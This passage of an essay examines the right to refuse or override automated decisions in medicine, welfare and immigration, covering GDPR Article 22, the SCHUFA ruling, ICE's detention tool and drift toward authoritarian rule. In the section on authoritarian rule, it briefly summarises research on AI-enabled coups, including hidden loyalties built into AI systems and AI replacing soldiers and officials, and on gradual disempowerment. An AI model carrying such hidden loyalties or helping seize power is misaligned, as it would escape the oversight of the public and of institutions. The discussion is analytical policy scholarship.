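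Another complaint is that a machine judges people by statistics about others. Huq answers that human judges generalise too, and that nobody minds when the state uses population data to require seat belts. He finds the complaint stronger when the state assigns blame for something in the past. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue would have believed otherwise if it had been red. The owner, who is out and believes it is blue because it usually is, would have believed that either way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the friend's kind of sensitivity. But the state mostly uses machine learning to make predictions, and Huq thinks the owner's kind of evidence is good enough for those.

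Huq sympathizes with the worry about power, but says it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct an imbalance by using a personal right. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly. He also notes that some people may prefer the machine. A welfare claimant who feels ashamed in front of an official might find an algorithm less humiliating.

His alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that meets common industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data. He leaves open what would satisfy privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up the idea and suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may eventually demand machine ones.

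### How far each side answers the other

The limits Huq sets on his argument leave room for refusal in medicine. He considers machine decisions inappropriate where a question has an ethical component, as the choice between a higher risk of stroke and a higher risk of bleeding does. Accuracy also counts for less in a hospital than in a welfare office, because a competent patient may already refuse a treatment that would save his life. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument from accuracy more broadly, on the grounds that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

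A system that is well calibrated across thousands of patients can still fail one whose falls are missing from its data. Huq himself describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Her case supports a right to have a person check the result more than a right to refuse the system beforehand. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This would suit claimants and defendants, who often cannot opt out of the decision.

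Huq's reply to the political argument is hard to rebut, because one patient's refusal will not change what the hospital buys. Ploug and Holm concede something similar in their later paper. A patient who refuses avoids the consequences of a faulty system but does not correct the fault, and he loses whatever benefit the system would have brought. As the benefits grow, more patients will give up the right in practice. Ploug and Holm therefore add a right to an independent second opinion, which could come from another AI system. That would help if the first system had misread a scan, but for the man with the irregular heartbeat, a second system that read the same record would miss the same falls.

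Huq wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning, but the mammography experiments have since provided some. Patients therefore have more reason to distrust a doctor who reads the AI's answer first, and to ask for a decision made without the AI.

Huq may also be asking for more justification than new rights usually have. Shany (2023) found that advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to refuse could meet that standard without following from a single principle. The case for it seems good when the patient's own values decide what is best, but weak when a refusal mainly harms others, as in Flint.

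### Article 22 and the human reviewer

The best-known legal right to refuse automated decisions is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for health data, and the regulation does not cover criminal investigations.

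Article 22 leaves a gap because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies if a bank's computer rejects a loan, but may not apply if an employee reads the computer's recommendation and then rejects the loan, even though the applicant gets the same result for the same reason. Guidance from European data protection authorities closes part of the gap by requiring that the human review be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Australian delegate who signs a funding level would fail that test, but a Medicare reviewer who can reject a recommended denial would probably pass it, even if she rarely rejects one.

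Outsiders can rarely tell whether a reviewer has done more than sign off. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This is good-practice advice, not an interpretation of the law, but the presumption would spare applicants from having to prove what the reviewer was thinking.

Even when Article 22 applies, it usually gives people less than a right to refuse in the sense used here. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human reviewer can still see the system's answer and start from it.

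### SCHUFA

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to lenders. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

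If the court had accepted that argument, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation of the score from either company. The lender did not know how the score was produced, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as having made a decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score.

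The judgment focuses on how much the score influences a decision rather than on who signs it. It could therefore apply to some welfare and medical systems in which a professional has the final say, but it leaves courts to decide how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement between staff and the score would not prove excessive reliance, as the Dane County bail trial showed, and few organisations know how often their staff would have decided differently without the score.

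It is also unclear how the ruling applies when one hospital both runs the software and employs the doctor. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the court worried that neither would be held responsible. In the hospital's case, a patient at least has a single organisation to complain to.

### Changes in Europe and Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would list when organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also let them treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the rewrite would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

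The change may not survive. The Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped it from an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the states' agreed position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that final negotiations can start once the European Parliament settles its position. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

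Britain loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the old article with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by machine in many more circumstances, provided they tell the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so the statute now includes a test for token review. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could weaken this test without a new act.

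### California and China

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that apply to businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses such technology and, in many cases, let them opt out. The opt-out comes closer to a real right of refusal than Article 22 does, because the business must then stop using the technology on that person's data.

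The opt-out has two large exceptions. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by having an employee who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A business can also withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In both cases, the person must do more than sign off on the output. But the rules do not bind government agencies, and California's privacy law exempts most medical records that other health privacy laws cover, so a welfare claimant or hospital patient will often have no opt-out. Defendants in the United States have a different protection. Huq cites a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under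 supervision in the community. The judge must also consider other factors, but the offender cannot have the score removed.

On paper, China's right to refuse automated decisions is among the clearest. It comes from Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. When an automated decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to let an organisation decide solely by automated means. The law also lets people sue an organisation that rejects such a request.

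A right to refuse protects people only if they can enforce it against the organisation that ignores it. A Chinese customer may well win against a shopping platform, because the state has little stake in the dispute. When a state body breaks the law, Article 68 leaves it to a higher body or the responsible regulator to order a correction. A citizen who refuses a score used by the local police is therefore asking the state to restrain itself, and China's courts answer to the ruling party. The same legal wording could give real protection in Germany but very little in China.

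*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that, even where courts are independent, the right has failed at everything people wanted from it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. It calls for other legal mechanisms to support human agency, since a person in the loop can no longer do so alone. This conclusion seems too harsh on the SCHUFA ruling, which gave a rejected applicant a claim against the company that had calculated the score. It better fits the many cases in which an employee's brief look at a decision is enough to exempt it from the law.

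### What doctors must tell patients

Patients can't refuse an AI system if they don't know it is being used. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of AI on the doctor-patient relationship* cites the right to informed consent in the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights. But consenting to a treatment does not obviously mean consenting to how the doctor chose it. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly gives patients a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions, and it is unclear whether professionals must disclose their use of AI at every step.

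Similarly, British patients may refuse treatment because they distrust the AI behind it, as *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains, but the law normally lets professionals decide how to process samples and which tests to run. A patient who can refuse an operation recommended by AI may therefore have no right to stop AI from analysing the slide that led to the recommendation.

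Some American states require disclosure when AI is used in health care. Since 2025, California has required clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. Here too, human review removes the protection, since the label is unnecessary if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Neither law gives patients a right to a diagnosis made without AI.

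The EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but it mainly regulates those who supply and use AI systems. In a 2025 commentary, Ploug and other researchers call on the EU to go further and give patients rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent and to seek a second opinion, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*.

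Doctors would still need to know what a refusal covers. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model may summarise the record, search the literature and suggest treatments all at once. They compare the model to a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who is involved, but they cannot dictate everything their surgeon consults. The doctor should ask what the patient objects to, say which uses of the model she can avoid and record what they agree.

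Temsah and colleagues give more weight to a demand to keep a patient's data out of a system than to one for extra staff and a separate workflow. They think a hospital need not maintain a complete parallel service without AI. That is reasonable for a tool that tidies notes, but for a diagnosis it could leave patients with no real right to refuse, because *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* is surely correct that refusal means something only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists.

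Nobody seems to know how many patients would refuse. Participants in the focus groups behind *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out and to correct the AI's mistakes, but this doesn't show how many would actually opt out. In October 2026, Temsah and colleagues still listed how many patients wish to decline, and why, as a question for research. A low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that patients are content, don't know about the software, or find the alternative too unpleasant.

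### How refusal becomes nominal

In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis because radiologists are scarce. In an early test, when given one X-ray from a patient with tuberculosis and one from a patient without it, the software identified which was which about 84 per cent of the time. Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that patients do not know that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it. They infer this from how the programmes work and from published documents, since no systematic research has established what patients in the region understand. Telling patients would take few resources. But where there is no radiologist, a patient who refuses the software may get no reading at all, which could easily be worse for him and for the people he might infect.

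In richer countries, a slow human alternative can have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the man with the irregular heartbeat has a 5 per cent risk of a stroke each year without a blood thinner and a third of that with one. If the software's recommendation is ready today and a doctor working without it can't see him for six weeks, waiting adds about 0.4 percentage points to his risk. He might accept that. A patient with a suspected cancer probably would not accept the delay, and the hospital could accurately record that she chose the AI, even though she did so to avoid the wait.

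Refusal can also look suspicious. Imagine that a welfare agency uses fraud-detection software to check 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and lets claimants ask for a human check instead. If 10 per cent of the fraudsters and 5 per cent of the honest claimants refuse the software, there are 20 fraudsters among 510 refusers, or about 4 per cent. If the software becomes familiar and only 0.5 per cent of honest claimants still refuse it, the same 20 fraudsters are among 69 refusers, or about 29 per cent. The remaining honest refusers have not changed their behaviour, but an investigator now has a statistical reason to look at them first. Some will stop refusing to avoid the attention, which further raises the share of fraudsters among those who still refuse.

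The agency can prevent this by forbidding staff to use a refusal as evidence, though investigators may find the refusal hard to ignore. Patients face milder suspicion. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a British pilot survey, compared patients who reject AI to opponents of vaccination. Temsah and colleagues reply that patients from a group poorly represented in the training data may have good reason to doubt that the model works for them.

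Another survey respondent asked what would happen once AI routinely reported scans and people had lost the skill or were no longer available. A hospital might then still list the right to refuse in its leaflet but have nobody who could read the scans without AI.

### What the human channel costs

A human channel needs trained staff, offices and records that people can use without the system, and much of this costs the same however few people come. The fixed cost per user is:

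fixed cost per user = total fixed costs ÷ number of users

Suppose an agency serves a million people and its human channel has fixed costs of 10 million a year. All the figures are invented:

| People who use the human channel | Fixed cost per user | Fixed cost per person the agency serves |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 10 |

As users leave, the channel seems to become 20 times as expensive per user, although the agency is spending no more on it than before and probably less, because staff have fewer cases to handle. A manager who looks at the cost per user will want to close it. Dividing the cost among everyone who could use the channel may lead a manager to compare it to a fire brigade, which people pay for whether or not they have a fire.

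Measures short of closing the human service can still lead to its closure. If the agency cuts staff to match demand, waits grow and more people switch to the software. If it charges users the full cost, each departure raises the fee for those who stay. By the time the fee reaches 2,000, only wealthy people can afford to refuse the software. Levesque (2024) calls this kind of advantage "analog privilege" and finds examples in legal services, where wealthy people keep human lawyers, and in content moderation, where a select few get human review.

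Agencies could share the cost. If a single team could handle all their cases, four agencies with 5,000 users each could run one channel for 10 million and cut the fixed cost from 2,000 to 500 per user. Some users would then have to travel further, which would give them another reason to accept the software.

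## How could decision support lead to authoritarian rule?

When an agency no longer lets people deal with a human official, they depend on the system and on whoever controls its settings. That dependence could gradually lead to authoritarian rule. Discretion would move from thousands of officials to the few people who configure the system, and they could change the outcome of every case at once. Managers would record and punish officials' departures from the system's recommendations. Eventually, rulers would no longer need the help of people who might refuse.

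### From many officials to a few designers

Dutch officials lost much of their discretion to computers decades before today's AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this change at the agency that awards student grants. Its officers once knew most of their students, sometimes phoned them to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one task meant standardising the tasks before it, so the officers had less and less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal.

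After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer made the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

The officers' discretion passed to the system's designers, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant and which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis compare these choices to legislation because the choices apply to everyone. An officer who misread the rule on travel costs would have affected only her own applicants, but the designers built their reading into the system for all students. An administrative court rejected that reading, so outsiders could still correct the designers. But the change had happened gradually over the years, and the country never explicitly debated whether it was desirable.

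Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that apply legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether nursing and policing would change in the same way. In *Algorithmic Rule*, a book on AI in Swedish public administration, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue that the problem arises even where an official makes the final decision, because employees often find it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to reject what the system proposes.

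### One setting, thousands of cases

The clearest example of a changed setting comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Since 2012 ICE has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which scores how likely a person is to flee or endanger the public and recommends whether to detain them while their case is pending. Until 5 June 2017 the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or leave the decision to a supervisor. That day ICE removed release as a possible recommendation and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

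The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, said it had removed the "release" recommendation from ICE's risk assessment tool to fit an executive order against "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

Because the change was sudden, Hausman (2025) could measure its effect in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. The share of people whom ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. President Trump had signed the executive order in January, so officers had known about the policy for months, yet releases halved when the software changed. A gradual shift in whom ICE was arresting would not explain such a sudden drop. But ICE changed several things at once, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the new flight-risk scores and the missing recommendation.

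Officers could still release people after ICE's software began recommending detention much more often. Before the change, they had overridden well over half of its recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. The override rate for detention recommendations hardly changed afterward. Hausman concludes that ICE had changed policy through its software.

ICE had already altered the tool several times. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstruct its history from records they obtained by suing the government. Within a month of its national introduction, the tool's recommendations and the supervisors' decisions looked like this:

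| | Tool's recommendation | Supervisors' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, but allow bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| Leave to the supervisor | 20% | – |

Even if supervisors had denied bond to everyone whose case the tool left to them, only about 67 per cent would have been detained without bond. They must therefore have denied bond to at least another 9 per cent against the tool's milder recommendation.

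In January 2014 ICE changed the scoring to match supervisors' decisions more closely, expecting fewer overrides. For example, it raised the severity of drug possession from low to medium and lowered the score at which a person counted as a moderate risk. Evans and Koulish found that these changes followed supervisors' habits. ICE had no evidence that people whom the tool rated low risk had gone on to commit crimes after release. *Learning from Disagreement* recommends using overrides to improve software, but ICE used them to make the tool repeat decisions that nobody had shown to be right.

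A year later, under President Obama, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond for anyone. It also made the flight-risk score depend heavily on whether a person had entered the country after 1 January 2014, a date taken from the administration's enforcement priorities. The department's inspector general found in 2015 that the tool was not effective at determining whom to release, according to The American Prospect. The Trump administration therefore took over a tool in 2017 that its predecessor had already changed to favour detention.

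### Recorded departures

A standard recommendation also lets managers see who departs from it. After June 2017, ICE officers became slightly more willing to release someone against the tool's advice, but their supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Hausman suggests that officers may have followed the tool so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to a supervisor.

Some Chinese courts apply similar scrutiny to judges. Their software compares a judge's ruling with earlier rulings in similar cases and issues a warning if, for instance, the sentence is much longer or shorter than usual. In some courts the warning also goes to a senior judge. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that judges who rejected the software's recommendation had to explain why in writing.

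In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, said in an opinion that AI may only assist judges, never replace them, however advanced it becomes. The opinion allows users to decline the AI's help, but it also lets courts use AI results to supervise judges and supports warnings about rulings that deviate from the norm. A judge who is free to ignore the AI's recommendation may therefore still have to defend her ruling to people who influence her career. It is unclear how strong this pressure is, because there is little independent evidence of how often a warning changes a ruling.

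Such monitoring also appears outside China, as in the plans for Australia's aged care override and UnitedHealth's reported forecast targets. But a Chinese judge has fewer places to turn if a superior misuses the warnings. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) find that China's government treats algorithmic systems mainly as a risk to stability, while the EU worries about a lack of trust and the United States about falling behind in innovation. A court system that answers to the ruling party can use the same warning to correct a careless sentence or to discourage an acquittal the party dislikes.

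### Fewer people to persuade

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. Officials can also resist quietly by losing a file or finding an exception.

Software could weaken this check. *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?* (Nasi, 2025) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who argues that AI lets authoritarian leaders build repression "at a lower cost" and with fewer "principal-agent concerns", which arise because the people who carry out an order may have aims of their own.

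Suppose a government orders a welfare agency to cut off benefits to the government's political opponents. The agency has 1,000 caseworkers with equal caseloads, and one in ten would refuse. About a tenth of the opponents would keep their benefits, and the government would have to replace 100 people to reach them. If a team of five can make the change in software, and each member has the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance that all five comply and every opponent loses their benefits is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. In the other 41 per cent of cases, a refusal could stop the order completely for a while, but the government would probably have to replace only one or two people.

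The calculation assumes that people decide independently. Officials may take courage from one another, and a large workforce can strike or alert the press. A small team of designers is easier to select for loyalty and to keep quiet.

No documented case shows a government using decision support to carry out a repressive order that its officials had refused. ICE is not an example, because most of its officers were already inclined to detain people. This last part of the mechanism is therefore a prediction, though researchers have observed both the shift of discretion to designers and the effect of a changed setting.

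### Rule without a villain, and with one

Theorists disagree about what the danger is and whether anyone has to intend it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand how the state reaches them and take part in the process. Under algocracy, or rule by algorithm, the reasoning may become too complex for people to follow. The state's decisions would then lose legitimacy, even if they were accurate and everyone involved meant well.

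ICE's tool is a poor example of this because it adds up points that a lawyer could check by hand. Outsiders couldn't follow it because ICE kept the scoring secret, and Evans and Koulish largely solved that problem by publishing it. Danaher worries more about systems that would remain incomprehensible after publication. Vinge and Fjaestad use the word more broadly. They argue that Sweden's long-standing right of access to official records is weakening in practice, although the law has not changed, because authorities cannot explain algorithmic decisions.

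In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. If AI takes over most of this work, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each agency automates to save money or because others have done so, and people lose influence as a side effect. Elections would continue, but voters would be relying on institutions that could function without them.

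Democracies already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, but this is only weak evidence that a state would still look after its people if it depended on hardly any of them. Pensioners vote, and they live in states that still depend on millions of other citizens.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how people could deliberately use AI to seize power with fewer human accomplices. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group. These scenarios require AI that can do the work of officials and soldiers, which is far more than ICE's scoring tool can do.

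A welfare agency might replace all its caseworkers with accurate software under an elected minister. Danaher's argument would not count against this if people could understand the decisions and take part in making the rules. Kulveit and colleagues would still have reason to worry, because the state would depend on fewer people. Davidson and colleagues would mainly ask whether the minister, or an engineer, could secretly make the software serve them. Decision support, where an official still signs each decision, is at most an early stage of the change that worries Kulveit, Davidson and their colleagues. It matters to them because officials who no longer exercise judgement are easier to replace.

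### The case against discretion

All of this assumes that officials' freedom to judge is worth having, but officials have often used it badly. In the Dutch student grants office, officers sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education, a judgement the computer that later replaced these officials could not make because it could not see how students arrived.

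Bovens and Zouridis point out that Weber, Hayek and Popper, who wrote about bureaucracy and freedom in the twentieth century, feared the arbitrary power of officials. From that point of view, software that applies the law identically to everyone completes the rule of law. With a speed camera, for example, there is no officer at the roadside who could let off a friend or take a bribe. The Supreme People's Court makes a similar case for its warnings, which it lists beside tools for preventing corruption. If a rich defendant has bribed a judge to get a short sentence, a comparison with similar cases might expose it.

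Discretion also failed at ICE. The tool's supporters had hoped it would limit detention, but officers and supervisors overrode it to detain more people, and ICE then rewrote it to suit them. *The Human Factor*, another study of the tool, likewise finds that local circumstances affected both how staff used the algorithm and how the agency edited it. A system that officers could not override might have released more people in 2013, but it would have released almost nobody after June 2017.

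Fixed rules can restrain rulers as well as officials. If a legislature passes a benefit formula and the agency publishes it, a minister can't quietly tell staff to be hard on a rebellious region, because anyone could compare a claimant's payment with the formula. This protection works only if the formula is public and the minister can't change it alone. ICE's tool had neither safeguard. Officials could also alter its scores, thresholds and recommendations without asking anyone outside the government.

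Rigid rules can be unjust too. Before 1990, a Dutch driver who convincingly showed that a speed sign had been missing could get a lower fine. After an automated system replaced case-by-case judgement, the law no longer allowed this. *Digital Discretion*, a literature review, suggests that such software can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

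Partial automation may be worse than either full automation or none. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when software fully supported them, but most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. They suggest that an office where people approve the computer's proposals may be only the "third-best option". Such an office loses the judgement of officials who are free to decide, and its decisions still lack the consistency that a complete rule would give.

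### What causes what

Hausman's study is good evidence that changing a setting can alter thousands of decisions while officials keep their formal authority. It does not show that the change made the United States less democratic. An elected president had campaigned on stricter immigration enforcement, and making officials carry out an elected government's policy is part of democracy. The democratic objection is that ICE changed the setting without a vote by lawmakers, and that the public learned of it from a Reuters investigation about a year later.

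Governments can reach the same end without software. In July 2025, ICE told its staff in a memo that a large group of immigrants was now subject to mandatory detention and could not ask an immigration judge for release on bond, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Issues Memo Eliminating Bond Hearings for Undocumented Immigrants*. Earlier administrations had generally reserved mandatory detention for people arrested at the border. ICE based the change on a new reading of an old law.

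The public responses differed, however. The memo prompted a flood of lawsuits, and within about 14 months hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy, as Villagran reported in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (2026). The software change led to a court order in New York only in March 2020, almost three years later. The comparison is not exact, because the memo went further. But lawyers can attack the legal claim in a memo, whereas after a change to a software recommendation each case still looks like an individual officer's decision. This may be the main advantage of software for a government that wants to avoid opposition.

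Authoritarian rule may also lead governments to adopt these tools. China's courts answered to the ruling party long before they had software to compare rulings. There is some evidence that causation runs both ways for surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. This suggests AI can help an existing autocracy survive, but the study covered facial recognition rather than decision support, in a country that was already authoritarian.

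No study has shown decision support turning a democracy into an authoritarian state. Such a study would be difficult because few countries have made that change since these tools became common, and governments that want more control may adopt both the tools and repressive policies. Nasi argues that AI's effect on democracy depends on the legal and political setting as well as the technology. Researchers could test this by checking whether officials in agencies with similar tools follow rulers' wishes more closely where courts are weaker.

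### Signs of drift

Until there is better evidence, people have to judge drift by what they can observe.

| | Ordinary administration | Possible drift |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to settings | The agency announces them and gives reasons | Outsiders discover them through leaks or lawsuits |
| Overrides | The agency checks which ones were right | It changes the tool or punishes staff to get fewer of them |
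| People affected | They know about the system and can contest its results | They don't know, and staff may not freely tell them |
| Watchdogs | They can inspect the system and publish what they find | They lose staff, access or independence |
| Court rulings and elections | Decisions change after the government loses | Decisions stay the same |

Secrecy alone is weak evidence of a move towards authoritarian rule, because stable democracies are often secretive about their software. Mark and Morison report that only 5 per cent of the AI systems reported in the Dutch government appear in its public register, and that France's family benefits agency at first refused to release its welfare-scoring code in case it helped fraudsters. Correction worked as it should in 2020, when a Dutch court struck down SyRI, a welfare fraud system whose indicators the government had kept secret. It would be more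 worrying if an agency became more secretive after a scandal, or if several signs appeared in the same place.

Several warning signs have appeared in US immigration enforcement. The immigration service uses software to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Lawfare reports that applicants do not learn that they have been flagged, and that the service expanded the tool nationally before the required privacy assessment had been approved. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that more than 80 per cent of the risk management entries in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI systems appear to be empty, and that the administration has severely diminished the department's civil rights office. A critic quoted by FedScoop says that the department has been inconsistent in giving written reasons when it moves a system to a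 lower risk class, but praised it for raising the class of an airport security tool. Poor record-keeping could explain some of these gaps, but not the weakening of the civil rights office.

The most telling sign is how an agency behaves after losing in court, because this shows whether anyone can still reverse its decisions. In March 2020 a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to stop refusing release to almost everyone and resume assessing people individually, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. ICE agreed to a settlement in 2022. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) records that lawyers for the detainees later told the court the office had released one person and offered bond to none between January 2024 and February 2025. Most of those months fell under President Biden, so neither the settlement nor a change of government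 had restored releases. A judge has since ordered ICE to comply and placed it under continued monitoring, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, a statement by The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case.

The dispute over the 2025 memo will be a larger test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an appeals court rejected the government's reading of the law in July 2026, and that some judges who had ordered bond hearings complained that the administration repeatedly violated their orders. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the dispute, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026). If the government loses and grants the hearings, that will show the courts can still correct it, but if it keeps detaining people without hearings, that will be much stronger evidence of drift toward authoritarian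 rule than anything in the software.

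## Which institutions could keep override and refusal in force?

After June 2017 an ICE officer still signed every decision to detain someone, so formally a person was checking the software. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws requiring this kind of oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people can't do this reliably.

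The requirement also makes a flawed system look acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but called its result a mere "second opinion" for staff to review when critics objected. The person in the loop may also take the blame for the system's errors. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, although his department had chosen the system and he admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

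Green's first claim does not hold in every workplace. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, for example, noticed many of the scores that were too low. But the second claim holds even where people check well. Someone who thinks the police should not scan faces at all would still object if investigators rejected every false match, and better checking would make the system harder to oppose.

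### Proof before adoption

Green would make an agency prove its case before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable in principle, since he thinks governments should ban some uses outright. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far independent evidence supports the algorithm:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
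|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help if tests show a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help if tests show a benefit | Only people decide |

The blood-thinner decision belongs in the top right cell even if the software is excellent, because the right choice depends partly on what the patient fears most. For decisions in that cell, the hospital would have to test the doctors and the software together. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on members of the public, then testing practitioners in a laboratory and, after adoption, monitoring overrides. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and software together before use.

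In the second stage, the public or an elected body has to approve the agency's report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Departments must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting.

This would be a demanding test. Judges in Dane County who saw the PSA score did not make significantly more accurate decisions, so on that evidence the county could not have justified adopting it. Australia's department of health could not have made its aged care algorithm binding without first comparing its results with expert judgement. The test would also delay useful systems. And approval can become a formality if councillors receive a long technical report the night before they vote.

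### Planning for overseers who fail

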